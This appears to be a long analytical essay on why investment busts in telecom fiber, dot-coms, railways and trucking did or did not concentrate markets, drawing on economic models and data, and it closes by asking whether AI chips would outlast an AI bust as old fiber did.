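*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn 2004) counts 7 national long-distance fiber networks in 1990 and 19 in 2001. Their combined length rose from about 83,000 route miles to 396,000, where a route mile counts once no matter how many fiber strands run along it. But almost half of the 2001 mileage was capacity that companies had leased from one another or swapped. If two companies each build 1,000 miles and exchange rights to use them, both can advertise a 2,000-mile network, though they have built only 2,000 miles in total.

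Hogendorn used company filings and maps to separate the network miles that companies owned from those they did not. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from 2,767 in 1990 to 674 in 2001 when calculated on total mileage, but only to 1,234 when calculated on owned miles. By Hogendorn's count, Global Crossing and XO owned none of the routes in what appeared to be their national networks in the United States.

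This distinction helps explain which companies left the market. A bankrupt fiber company that owned its trenches usually went on competing, as the railroads had, because the trenches had no other use. A company that mainly held leased rights could shrink or disappear. EPIK, a Florida company, shrank from 11,500 miles to 1,244 in one year.

Hogendorn concludes that only the swapping and leasing were excessive and that construction was fairly moderate. This seems to understate the overbuilding. Companies doubled the route miles they owned between 1996 and 2001, while the industry's inflation-adjusted revenue per owned mile fell by nearly 40%. Route miles also don't count the strands in each trench, which made up much of the surplus. The study is more convincing on competition. By selling one another access to their networks, the builders created many more competitors than there were separate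 networks in the country, which helped cause the collapse in their prices.

### Who bought the networks

Dozens of telecom companies went bankrupt. The cable builder 360networks filed in 2001. Global Crossing followed in January 2002, then Williams Communications in April and the internet carrier Genuity in November. WorldCom, the largest, filed in July 2002 after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. It listed about $107 billion in assets, more than any earlier bankrupt American company. AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 never filed, and by Hogendorn's figures they owned 46% of the national networks' mileage, although Hogendorn writes that almost all of those networks were in bankruptcy in 2002.

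Companies often came out of bankruptcy with less debt and resumed competing. WorldCom emerged in 2004 as MCI, with its debts cut from about $41 billion to under $6 billion. Dreazen had warned that such companies could undercut their rivals and cause more failures. But reducing debt did not always keep a company solvent. McLeodUSA, which Hogendorn counts among the national networks, went bankrupt in 2002 and again in 2005, according to the Australian consultancy Caslon.

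Companies with another source of cash were more likely to survive. In 2000, Qwest used its highly valued shares to buy US West, the local telephone company for 14 western states. When Qwest came close to bankruptcy in 2002, it sold US West's telephone directories for about $7 billion. Level 3's shares lost more than 95% of their value, but in July 2002 a group that included Warren Buffett invested $500 million in the company so it could buy weaker rivals.

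Level 3 bought other carriers' networks over the next decade. It agreed to buy Genuity's for $242 million soon after Genuity filed for bankruptcy, and in 2005 it bought the former Williams network for roughly $700 million in cash and shares. Its purchase of Broadwing shows how much an owner's return depended on timing. Cincinnati Bell had paid about $3.2 billion for Broadwing in 1999, including debt, and in 2003 agreed to sell it for under $130 million. Level 3 paid $1.4 billion for it in 2007, after Broadwing had absorbed another company and demand had recovered. In 2011 Level 3 bought Global Crossing, which a Singaporean company had rescued after its bidding partner withdrew because of a US security review.

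Level 3 owned 7% of the national routes in 2001. If each of its purchases included all the mileage that Hogendorn had recorded, it owned about a quarter by early 2007, more than AT&T. CenturyLink, a local telephone company, bought Qwest in 2011 and Level 3 in 2017, which gave it roughly a third.

| US long-distance fiber | HHI, all route miles | HHI, owned route miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2,767 | 2,767 |
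| 1996 | 2,529 | 2,561 |
| 2001 | 674 | 1,234 |
| Early 2007 (rough estimate) | – | About 1,700 |
| End of 2017 (rough estimate) | – | 2,000–2,200 |

The last two rows apply the later purchases to Hogendorn's mileages for 2001 and do not account for routes that companies built or abandoned afterward. By this estimate, the mergers reversed more than half of the fall in concentration, but the market was still less concentrated sixteen years later than before the boom. Competition was weaker on some individual routes, and the Justice Department made CenturyLink give up dark fiber on 30 of them before it could buy Level 3.

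### Fewer competitors for local service

Local service depends on the wire into each home or office, so surplus fiber between Chicago and Denver doesn't help a customer who has only one wire. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to create competition by making the established local companies lease parts of their networks to newcomers at regulated prices. The newcomers often complained about the service they received. Richmond Fed reporting describes companies in Virginia and West Virginia that repeatedly accused Verizon of serving their customers badly, which Verizon denied.

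Established companies were already merging during the boom. The breakup of AT&T in 1984 had created seven regional "Bell" companies, and only four were left by the summer of 2000.

The loss of finance, weaker leasing rules and further mergers then reduced local competition. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, which leased telephone lines to sell fast internet access, all went bankrupt in 2001. The leasing rules were still very favorable to them then, so later court decisions can't explain their failure. Many newcomers building their own local networks, including XO and e.spire, also failed in 2001 and 2002. They had borrowed heavily and could not raise more money.

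Yet newcomers as a group kept gaining customers. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) figures show their share of local telephone lines rising from about 8% at the end of 2000 to 18.5% at the end of 2004, before falling. The growth came largely from companies that leased a complete service from a Bell company and sold it under their own names. Long-distance companies such as AT&T and MCI could do this without building local networks.

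In March 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the rules that made this possible, and in June the government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. AT&T announced in July that it would stop seeking new household customers. The following January it agreed to sell itself to SBC, one of the Bell companies, for $16 billion. SBC took the AT&T name when the purchase closed in November 2005. Verizon agreed to buy MCI two weeks after SBC and AT&T reached their agreement. It paid about $8.5 billion, compared with the $37 billion that WorldCom had agreed to pay for MCI in 1997.

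AT&T was also losing customers to mobile plans with free long-distance calls, and by the end of 2003 regulators had let the Bell companies sell long-distance service in every state. AT&T needed to offer local service to compete with the Bells' packages, and the ruling took away its cheapest way of doing so. The change in the rules probably did more than the crash to reduce the number of telephone companies serving households. In internet access and business service, newcomers needed their own equipment or networks, and the loss of financing hurt them earlier and more than the change in the rules did.

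After the 1996 act, Noam's revenue-weighted average of the HHIs for six telecom services rose from a low of 1,828 to 2,261 in 2005, or 2,494 including AT&T's purchase of BellSouth. Noam argues that the companies merged to regain control over prices, as the railroads had, and that the government accepted mergers it would once have refused. When SBC and AT&T discussed merging in 1997, FCC chairman Reed Hundt called the idea "unthinkable." In 2005 the Justice Department allowed the SBC and Verizon deals after requiring the companies to give up fiber connections to several hundred buildings.

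Noam's national index doesn't show how little choice a household had, since SBC and Verizon seldom competed for the same home. It also leaves out new competition from cable television companies such as Comcast and Cox, which sold internet access, and later telephone service, over their own wires. Many Americans therefore ended up choosing between one telephone company and one cable company, both of which owned networks that predated the boom.

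### The equipment makers

Companies that sold equipment to the networks suffered as soon as construction stopped. Shipments of telecom equipment began to fall sharply in 2000, according to Gasman (2005). Traffic was still doubling every year, but suppliers earn money from new orders, and customers with 97% of their fiber dark had little reason to place any. Some customers could not pay for what they had already ordered. Lucent, the former manufacturing arm of AT&T, had promised them around $8 billion in loans and guarantees to buy its products.

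Odlyzko expected the glut to do less harm in optical and routing equipment than in fiber, because companies would soon need to replace obsolete equipment. He was right that equipment orders would return before new fiber construction did, but they returned too late for the largest manufacturers. Lucent cut its staff from about 153,000 in 1999 to around 30,000 in 2005 and merged with the French company Alcatel the next year. Nokia bought the combined company in 2016.

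Nortel, which at its peak made up more than a third of the value of Canada's main share index, survived the crash but went bankrupt in January 2009, and its creditors sold it in pieces. Ericsson bought most of the mobile network business, Ciena bought the optical equipment business, and a group including Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion for about 6,000 patents, more than any of Nortel's operating businesses sold for.

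The telecom crash was only partly to blame for Nortel's failure, which came eight years later, after an accounting scandal and a global financial crisis. Huawei had also become a serious competitor with lower prices. Telecom equipment manufacturing still became more concentrated, and the buyers were mostly other manufacturers. So much of Lucent's value was in its research staff and customer relationships that nobody could revive it by buying its factories cheaply, as Level 3 did with fiber routes.

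### How many dot-coms survived

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, found that 48% of 788 internet companies survived to the end of the study in 2004. Lists of famous companies overstate either success or failure, so the researchers took their sample from the funding requests that one American venture capital fund had received. Of the 1,142 businesses in those requests, 1,003 planned to earn revenue from the internet. The researchers excluded 205 of these because they never had both a website and something to sell, and another ten because their records were incomplete.

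A business counted as a survivor if the same company, or one that had bought it, still offered the service. Only 57 of the survivors had been acquired. Counting those as exits would lower the survival rate to about 41%, still much higher than the dot-coms' reputation suggests. The sample includes only companies whose founders had approached one fund in the northeastern United States, but it seems to contain more weak companies than average, which would make the survival rate too low. Another study similarly found that 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses were still active two years after the stock market hit bottom in September 2002, according to an article reposted by CIO Index.

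The dot-coms' yearly exit rate averaged about 14%, close to the 15% of American car makers in 1900–1909 and below the 30% of tire makers in their shakeout year of 1921. Investors could still lose heavily on a company that survived. A website with six employees counts the same as Amazon in this study, so the results don't measure how sales were distributed.

Companies with venture capital were no more likely to survive than companies without it. Goldfarb and colleagues attribute this to a strategy called "Get Big Fast," in which a company spends heavily to win customers before anyone else can, in the belief that an early lead will be permanent. In 1999, Toby Lenk, the chief executive of the online toy shop eToys, dismissed competition from Toys "R" Us and Walmart, saying, "We have first mover advantage." eToys was bankrupt by March 2001.

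The paper explains the strategy's popularity with a model of herding. Each venture capitalist has a private opinion about a startup and can see what others are funding, but not yet whether those investments have worked. After enough venture capitalists make large bets, the next one reasonably assumes that the others know something and ignores their own doubts. They change course only when results arrive. For online shops, the results came after the Christmas season of 1999, when sales doubled or trebled but profits didn't appear.

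In the model, venture capitalists then learn from the failures and switch to smaller, more sensible projects. Their investors can see that earlier projects failed, but not that the strategy has changed. They also know that a venture capitalist shares in the gains and loses little if a bet fails, so they withdraw just as the investments are improving. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

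Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that too few companies entered the market, first because founders thought one large rival had already won and later because they couldn't get funding. High survival rates are consistent with this, but there could also be a simpler explanation: a small website costs very little to keep open. The collapse in funding is much stronger evidence that a crash can protect existing companies from newcomers with good plans.

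### Amazon's bond

In February 2000, Amazon borrowed €690 million, about $680 million, from European investors by selling *convertible bonds*, which lenders can exchange for shares at a set price. The Nasdaq peaked on March 10. A few months later, Amazon would have found it very hard to borrow that much on similar terms. In June, an analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers warned that the company could run out of cash within a year.

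Amazon's accounts show how much the timing mattered. Its customers paid immediately and it paid suppliers weeks later, so its cash was always highest just after Christmas. It ended 2000 with $1.1 billion in cash and securities, but by the end of March 2001, after paying its suppliers for the holiday season, it had about $640 million. Without the bond, it would have had almost nothing left, even after saving roughly $45 million in first-year interest.

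Amazon might still have survived without the money. Its managers would probably have cut costs sooner than January 2001, when they laid off 1,300 people. They might also have sold shares at a low price or found a partner, as they did when AOL invested $100 million that summer. Suppliers could have made survival harder, though, because a publisher that doubts a retailer's future can demand payment in advance, which uses up cash even faster. Amazon made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001.

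Amazon's bond gave it about a year more to become profitable, but raising money at the right moment was not enough to save a bad business. Pets.com, in which Amazon owned a large stake, sold shares to the public for $82.5 million in the same month as the bond and closed in November. Webvan, an online grocer, raised hundreds of millions more and failed in 2001 after rushing to build warehouses in many cities. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* describes how Webvan's competitor FreshDirect started in New York and improved its system there before trying to expand.

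### Why the dominant companies came later

If the crash had created today's concentration, the leading companies should have gained most of their lead when their rivals were failing. Amazon partly fits this pattern, because the bust removed eToys and many other online shops and made new ones hard to fund. But Amazon still had less than a tenth of American online retail sales in 2000, and its largest competitors were store chains that the crash had not hurt much. Amazon gained most of its lead later, as it built warehouses, opened its website to other sellers and introduced its Prime delivery subscription in 2005.

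The crash does even less to explain the dominance of eBay and Facebook. eBay was already the leading auction site before the crash, because buyers and sellers attracted each other. This is a *network effect*, in which each new user makes the service more useful to the others. Facebook was founded in 2004 and overtook MySpace, which had also started after the crash. Network effects were strong enough to produce a leader in auctions without a bust, and in social networking several years after one.

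Like Amazon, Google benefited from good timing. It raised $25 million in June 1999, spent it carefully and was profitable by 2001. In 2000, Odlyzko recalls, most people thought that neither online search nor online advertising had a business case, so few investors were funding rivals. Failed startups had also left many skilled programmers looking for work at lower salaries, as Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* (2025) points out. Those conditions helped Google grow, but any young company that still had money could have benefited from them. Google's later dominance owed more to the quality of its search results, the data it collected from users and an advertising system that became more valuable as more advertisers joined.

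The promoters of Get Big Fast had therefore been right that the internet would produce a few very large winners, but mostly wrong about which markets would produce them and how soon anyone could tell. Pet food, for example, had no network effect strong enough to justify the cost of buying customers. The crash determined which companies still had money when the better opportunities became clear, and it left newcomers short of funding for two or three years. It had much less influence on which markets would come to be dominated by a single company.

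## Why does a bust sometimes leave fewer firms, and sometimes not?

Britain had more railway companies after its crash than before, while American households ended up with fewer telephone companies to choose from. A bust can raise or lower the number of firms because it reduces customer spending, equipment prices and the amount lenders will finance, all at once. It also ends a boom in which companies may have been charging unusually low prices.

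### How a boom pushes prices down

Young technology companies often have no profits, so investors tend to value them by revenue or market share. Queirós (2024), in *Asset bubbles and product market competition*, bases a model on this practice. If a company's shares rise whenever it sells more, it has a reason to sell at a loss. During the dot-com boom, Kozmo offered its services for free, and AllAdvantage paid people to use its service. Analysts who valued Amazon between 1997 and 1999 stressed sales growth and largely ignored operating margins.

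Suppose the leading company in an industry can make a product for $8 and its rivals can make it for $10. The leader normally charges just under $10 and keeps about $2. Suppose also that each sale adds $1.50 to what investors will pay for a company's shares, beyond what its profits justify. The rivals can then break even at $8.50, so the leader has to cut its price to match. If each sale adds $3, the price falls to $7, below even the leader's cost. The leader still comes out $2 ahead, but that gain now comes from investors. When investors stop paying the extra amount, the rivals need $10 again and the leader can put its price back up, so competition has weakened even though no company has closed or merged.

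A bubble can also fund companies' entry into a market. *Asset Bubbles and Product Market Competition* (Queirós, 2021) presents an earlier version of the model, in which companies pay a fixed cost every year. A company that expects to earn $7 million before a fixed cost of $10 million will enter only if it can sell more than $3 million of overpriced shares. After a crash, it will leave because it can no longer cover its loss this way.

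The dot-com figures follow this pattern. Queirós measured the average markup, the ratio of sales to direct production costs, in computer and electronics manufacturing, software publishing, telecommunications, and data processing. Markups fell in all four industries from 1995 until 2000 or 2001 and rose after the crash. The same was true of companies already in business in 1995, so low-priced newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

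The 2021 paper extends the comparison to 47 American industries from 1990 to 2019. When an industry's share prices were one standard deviation higher than usual relative to its past earnings, markups the next year were about 2 percentage points lower. The number of listed companies grew about 1.2 points faster.

Queirós does not treat these correlations as proof of cause. A new technology could by itself raise share prices and attract competitors, and a glut of fiber would have depressed telecom prices regardless of how investors valued market share. The rise in markups after 2001 is also ambiguous because the averages weight every company equally, so they rise when loss-making companies disappear, even if the survivors don't change their prices. This may partly explain why telecom markups recovered while the price of a long-distance circuit was still falling by half or more each year.

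### When debt decides who survives

Debt can stop a company from making worthwhile investments, a problem economists call *debt overhang*. A cable company might owe $100 million and have a network now worth only $70 million. A $10 million upgrade would add $15 million to the network's value. But new investors would not pay for it, because the network would then be worth $85 million, still less than the debt, and the lenders would have first claim on all of it. The upgrade will happen only if the lenders pay for it or give up part of what they are owed, which is why a bankruptcy that cuts debts can make a company more competitive.

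The best test of whether debt matters more than efficiency comes from trucking. In 1980 Congress removed many of the federal controls on which companies could carry freight and what they could charge, and competition became much tougher. Zingales (1997), in *Survival of the Fittest or the Fattest?*, found that truckers with more debt before deregulation were less likely to survive it, even compared with equally efficient companies. Debt seems to have hurt them partly by cutting their investment. Some efficient truckers therefore failed because of what they had borrowed before deregulation.

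The number of trucking companies still rose. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation* cites Transportation Department counts of 18,045 general freight carriers in 1980 and 30,481 at the end of 1984, even though 549 intercity trucking companies closed that year. One person could start a business with a truck bought on credit, so newcomers easily outnumbered the failures. Deregulation was not an investment bust, and lenders were still willing to finance those trucks. If debt had bankrupted the same companies while credit for newcomers dried up, as it did for internet startups in 2001, the number of carriers would probably have fallen.

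### Forced sales and deep pockets

A failing company may have to sell its equipment quickly. Its competitors would normally pay the most, since they know how to use it, but they are often short of cash for the same reasons the company is failing. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, argue that this makes specialized assets cheap in bad times. The discount grows when the whole industry has borrowed heavily, according to *Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value, and Endogenous Capital Structure Heterogeneity* (2021).

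Who buys the equipment after a bust depends on how many competitors still have cash. Imagine a fiber network that is worth $100 million to a telecom company and $60 million to an outside investor, who would have to hire people to run it. Two telecom companies with cash would bid against each other until the price was close to $100 million. If only one has cash, it can win by bidding slightly more than $60 million. Either way the industry has one fewer owner, but the second buyer also gets a bargain that leaves it stronger for the next sale. If no telecom company has cash, the investor buys the network and the number of owners stays the same. The telecom crash produced sales to both competitors and outsiders. Level 3 bought rivals with new money from Warren Buffett and others, while a Singaporean company rescued Global Crossing.

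A rich competitor may also be able to cause a firm to fail. Investors in a young company can't easily tell whether weak results come from bad luck or bad management, so they may threaten to stop funding it if results are poor. This gives managers a reason to do a good job, but Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) point out in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* that it also gives rivals a reason to make the results poor. A competitor with plenty of cash can cut its prices until the young company misses its targets and loses its funding. Investors could protect the company by promising to keep funding it through poor results, but its managers would then have less to fear from doing a bad job.

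This strategy, sometimes called deep-pocket competition, is expensive. The company that cuts its prices bears the loss, and any other survivor shares the benefit. It also fails against a startup that raised several years' money in advance, as Amazon did in February 2000. A bust makes the strategy cheaper, because investors are already nervous and one bad quarter may be enough to cut off a startup's funding. Investors' nervousness also makes the strategy hard to detect afterward. NorthPoint and Rhythms, young internet access companies that failed in 2001, would have struggled to raise money whether or not anyone was trying to ruin them.

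Companies with little debt create the opposite problem, because they can stay in the market too long. *Debt and Creative Destruction* (He and Matvos, 2012) describes two companies in a declining industry, each losing money while it waits for the other to leave. Debt makes a company leave sooner, which hurts its owners but can benefit society by shortening a wasteful contest. A bust among cautious borrowers may therefore leave more companies than the market can support, at least for a while.

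Large unrecoverable, or sunk, costs have a similar effect. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* compares 31 chemical products and finds more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. In chemicals, sunk costs seem to have given existing producers a reason to stay, as they did for Britain's half-built railways, more than they kept newcomers out, which is the effect people usually associate with them.

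### How many firms can a smaller market support?

Finance affects which companies survive a bad year or two. Over a longer period, the number of companies also depends on whether the market is big enough for each one to earn back what it has to spend to compete. The standard account is John Sutton's book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), and *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) sets out the algebra of its two main models.

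In the simpler model, every company pays the same fixed cost F to enter, and customers spend a total of S whatever the price. The N companies in the market sell identical goods that cost c each to make, and each company decides how much to produce. The resulting price is c × N/(N−1), so six companies charge 20% more than c and three charge 50% more. Each company sells S(N−1)/(cN²) units at a margin of c/(N−1), which gives it a profit of S/N² before the entry cost.

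Companies keep entering until that profit just covers F. Setting S/N² equal to F gives N = √(S/F). If S is 36 and F is 1, the market has room for six companies, each earning back the 1 it spent to enter. If customers' spending halves to 18, N falls to 4.2, which leaves room for four. If the cost of entry also halves, perhaps because bankrupt companies are selling their equipment at half price, N returns to six. A bust that reduces demand and entry costs in the same proportion would therefore leave the number of companies unchanged in the long run.

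How soon the number of companies falls depends on when each has to pay F again. Suppose the market halves after all six have paid. Each now earns 18/36, or 0.5, which is too little to justify entering but better than nothing, so none has a reason to leave. If they borrowed the money, they will probably default, and their lenders will take over and keep the business running, as American railroads' creditors did. The number falls toward four only when the equipment wears out and some owners don't replace it, or when companies merge before then.

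A railway pays for most of its route once. Rails and engines wear out, but a tunnel or an embankment can last more than a century, so a company that should never have built its line can still run it for decades. A frontier AI developer has to pay again for each new generation of models, because customers can switch to a competitor's better one. A fall in demand could therefore reduce the number of developers that build the next generation, whereas a railway in the same position would keep running. A developer that dropped out could still sell access to its existing model, but it would no longer be at the frontier.

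The tougher the price competition, the fewer companies a market can support. If two companies sold identical products and fought an all-out price war, they would drive the price down to the cost of production and neither would recover F, so the market can support only one. By the same logic, the ban on American railroad cartels reduced the number of separate railroads that could expect to cover their costs.

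The effects of a merger don't necessarily last in a market that new companies can enter. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, describes models in which a merger reduces output at first, and new companies then enter until customers are no worse off than before. But new companies need money, and in 2001, when investors had almost stopped financing internet companies, a merger between two online shops was much less likely to attract a new competitor than it would have been in 1999.

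### When companies compete on quality

In Sutton's other model, companies choose how much to spend on improving their product, through research or advertising, before they compete for customers. The more they spend, the more it costs to be a serious competitor. Sutton calls this spending an *endogenous* sunk cost because the companies choose the amount.

The result depends on how quickly the cost of quality rises, which Sutton measures with γ. If γ is 4, doubling a product's quality multiplies its upfront cost by 2⁴, or 16. In this model, a company that makes its product 1% better than its rivals' raises its profit before upfront costs by about 2(N−1)²/N percent. The improvement adds γ percent to those costs. Companies keep improving their products until the extra profit equals the extra cost, and newcomers keep arriving until total profit equals total cost. Both conditions hold when

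(N−1)²/N = γ/2.

The equation for N no longer includes market size. With γ at 4, N is about 3.7 whether customers spend 36 or 36 billion, so there is room for three companies. In a market of 36, three companies would each spend about 2.7 on quality and earn 4 before subtracting that spending. If a fourth entered, each would earn only 2.25 and spend about 2.5 on quality, so all four would lose money.

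| Total customer spending (S) | Companies if the entry cost is fixed at 1 | Companies if they compete on quality (γ = 4, minimum entry cost 1) | Upfront spending per company, competing on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

When the market halves, each of the three companies halves its spending and all three survive, though the product is worse than it would have been. The number of companies falls only if the market shrinks below 9, the smallest size at which three companies can cover the minimum cost of entry.

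The cheaper it is to improve quality, the fewer companies there will be, because a leader can pull ahead more easily. The market supports two companies when γ is 2 and five when γ is 8. Nobody can estimate γ for AI from training costs alone, because quality in this economic model means what customers will pay for. A developer might spend ten times as much on a model that scores far higher on mathematics tests and find that most office workers would not pay any more for it.

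The equation is also a special case that holds only if the minimum cost of entry has a particular relationship to the cost of raising quality. If entry costs more than that, a smaller market supports fewer companies. If it costs less, a smaller market can support more, because no company finds it worthwhile to spend heavily to get ahead of the others. In Polo's model, which is based on advertising, the number of companies is limited however large the market becomes, unless customers respond weakly to advertising. Across these models, a large market doesn't guarantee many competitors when spending on quality wins customers, but the exact number depends on the assumptions.

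The three companies also have to cut their spending together. Suppose the market has fallen to 18 and one of them spends much more than the others. By a calculation from the same model, it would have to spend about 4.3 to make both rivals start losing money, and would lose about 0.5 itself. A company that relied on this one product could not sustain that loss for long, but one with large profits elsewhere could, and might think it worthwhile if it expected a rival to skip the next round. Competition over quality then becomes competition over who can sustain losses, and a shrinking market may lose companies that it could support according to Sutton's equation.

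One general-purpose product also tends to concentrate a market more than many specialized ones do. In later work, which Sheldon also describes, Sutton asks whether spending on one line of research takes customers away from products based on other lines. If customers have very different needs, an industry can spend heavily on research and still have many companies, each leading in its own niche. But if one improvement makes a product better at everything, the biggest spender can win customers in every niche. An AI model that writes code, answers medical questions and edits video is closer to this second case, though specialized models could still survive where customers want something cheaper or more private.

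Sutton's evidence comes from twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Larger national markets could generally be less concentrated for products such as salt and sugar, where advertising matters little, but were often still concentrated for heavily advertised products. This evidence supports the difference between the two models, but it compares large countries with small ones. A market that suddenly shrinks may behave differently because its companies have already borrowed and built for a larger one.

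### Shakeouts without a crash

Many industries lose most of their companies while sales are still growing. In the United States the number of tire makers peaked at over 270 in 1922 and fell by more than half by about 1930, although Americans kept buying more tires. The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald argued in 1994 that new technology, such as the Banbury rubber mixer introduced in 1916, had made large-scale production much cheaper. Companies that mastered the new methods expanded, prices fell, and companies that had not kept up went out of business. Technology may not explain all the exits, because a sharp recession in 1920–21 had already hurt the industry, but companies kept leaving for years after demand recovered.

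The economist Steven Klepper thought that shakeouts could happen without a single big invention. An improvement that costs $1 million and saves $1 per tire pays off for a company that sells two million tires but not for one that sells 200,000. Larger companies therefore make more improvements, their costs fall faster, and they grow larger still. Eventually the price falls too low for newcomers to enter or for most small companies to stay. Companies that entered early have had longer to grow, so they are the most likely to survive.

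Farm biotechnology also consolidated without a bust. In the 1980s it had many small startups doing basic research. In the 1990s companies began to sell genetically modified crops, for which they needed useful genes, techniques for inserting them into plants, and high-quality seed. Buying a company that owned one of these was often easier than negotiating a license. A wave of mergers ran from 1994 to 2000, and the six largest companies' share of American patents in the field rose from 36% to 50%. Sheldon considers rising research costs of the kind Sutton described a plausible explanation, but does not test it.

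### Telling the explanations apart

Counting companies before and after a crash can't distinguish between these explanations, because several of them predict that the number will fall. They differ on when it falls and which companies leave.

If finance is the main cause, companies with similar products and costs should fare differently depending on how much they owe and when it is due. The most convincing test would compare companies whose loans came due just before the crash with those whose loans came due just after, because much of that difference in timing would be luck. If the cause is a market too small to repay a fixed cost, the number of companies should fall slowly where equipment lasts a long time and quickly where it has to be replaced every few years. If companies compete on quality, they should cut research spending first, and their number might hardly change.

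Klepper's theory predicts that the decline in the number of firms will favor early entrants and begin whether or not there is a crash. Jovanovic and MacDonald's theory predicts a faster decline once an important new technology has spread, with the companies that adopted it surviving. If investors had been subsidizing low prices, prices should rise soon after share prices fall, even in markets that have lost no companies. Testing any of these predictions requires local figures as well as national ones, as Campbell and Turner's route measurements showed for British railways.

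More than one explanation can apply to the same industry. A shortage of finance best explains the American telecommunications failures of 2001, but the change in the leasing rules better explains why AT&T retreated from household service in 2004.

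## Would AI chips and data centers help newcomers as old track and fiber did?

Railroad track and fiber routes often outlived the companies that built them, so the public got something in return for investors' losses. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that an AI bust could leave fewer companies in control of the industry without giving the public a similar benefit. He bases this on how long the assets last and who keeps the value they create.

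### The argument

Kshirsagar finds the same pattern in electricity. Samuel Insull's empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, but the power plants of that period had useful lives of 40 to 50 years.

Railroad, power and telecom companies also could not capture most of the value their customers created. A railroad charged an Iowa farmer by weight and distance, and the farmer kept the gains from growing crops for a larger market. The railroad could not tell which farms were most productive, and it would have struggled to run one itself. Utilities and telecom carriers faced similar limits with factories and websites.

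Kshirsagar thinks AI lacks both protections. He expects chips to become obsolete within one to three years, so a bankrupt company's chips would be of little use to a newcomer. Cloud companies charge for each unit of text that a model processes, and no regulator caps the price. They can see from usage which of their customers' applications are succeeding, and they already sell software that competes with some of those applications. After a bust, only companies with large, steady cash flows could keep replacing their chips. Kshirsagar calls this "consolidation without spillovers."

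The historical part of the argument mostly holds, but some of the limits on railroads came from rate regulation that took effect late, so AI companies' freedom to set prices may not be permanent either. Newcomers also rarely benefited by buying old assets. Most internet startups of the 2000s never owned a fiber route and instead paid for bandwidth that had become cheap. Whether a bust would make computing cheap to rent, and for how long, matters more to a newcomer in AI than whether it could buy old chips.

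### How long chips last

An AI chip can stop being useful because it breaks or because running it no longer pays. Even heavily used chips can last five years or more before breaking. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that France's Jean Zay supercomputer keeps its chips busy 85–94% of the time for five or six years, then moves them to lighter work for several more. Nvidia's finance chief, whose company sells the chips, said that some six-year-old ones were still running at full utilization (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025). These lifespans contradict the estimate of an unnamed Google architect, cited in Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, that chips in use 60–70% of the time survive one or two years, or three at most.

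For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, AI chips released in 2018, and ran it for a year. It had eight hardware failures, only one of which was an AI chip. They had tested the chips first and rejected the weak ones, so an untested batch would probably do worse. A study by Meta found a failure rate of 9% a year, according to Channels TV (2025). Even at that rate, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years.

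Obsolescence is a better argument for expecting AI chips to have short lives. Kshirsagar points out in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) that a data center has limited power, so an old chip uses electricity that a newer one could do more work with. Bitcoin mining is a worrying but imperfect precedent. David Rosenthal's *Depreciation* (2025) puts the economic life of mining machines at 16 months, although their owners spread the cost over five years. Miners compete for a fixed number of new coins, so every better machine reduces what the old ones earn. Demand for AI, however, can grow, and in 2026 it grew fast enough to raise the rents on old chips.

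Rents for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, show how quickly the outlook can change. They fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025, and Kshirsagar concluded that owners were barely covering their running costs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing contracts from two or three years earlier at the original price. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) put the cloud rate at $3.28 by September, up 22% in a month. These figures cover different kinds of rental, so the direction is more reliable than the exact increase. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, cost about twice as much to rent.

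Resale prices held up too. In March 2026, Cao and colleagues found used H100s selling for $18,500, about 60% of the roughly $30,000 a new one had cost. The analyst Gil Luria had warned in December 2025 that chips lose 85–90% of their value within three to four years, but the steep losses came later in a chip's life. An A100 from 2020 had lost 84% of its launch price after almost six years, and the V100 had fallen from $10,000 to $60.

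A shortage of new chips supported these prices, because companies that couldn't get enough of them turned to old ones. By the end of November 2026, a few signs suggested that the shortage was easing. Anthropic had handed back some chips and SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11, Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who described startups quietly trying to get rid of capacity. Yet B200 rents on one index had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

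### What is a two-year-old chip worth?

Companies *depreciate* their chips, which means they spread the purchase price over the chips' expected life. If a company expects a $30,000 chip to last three years, it reports a cost of $10,000 a year and values the chip at $10,000 in its accounts after two years. If it expects the same chip to last six years, it reports $5,000 a year and values the chip at $20,000 after two years, even though it paid the same amount of cash.

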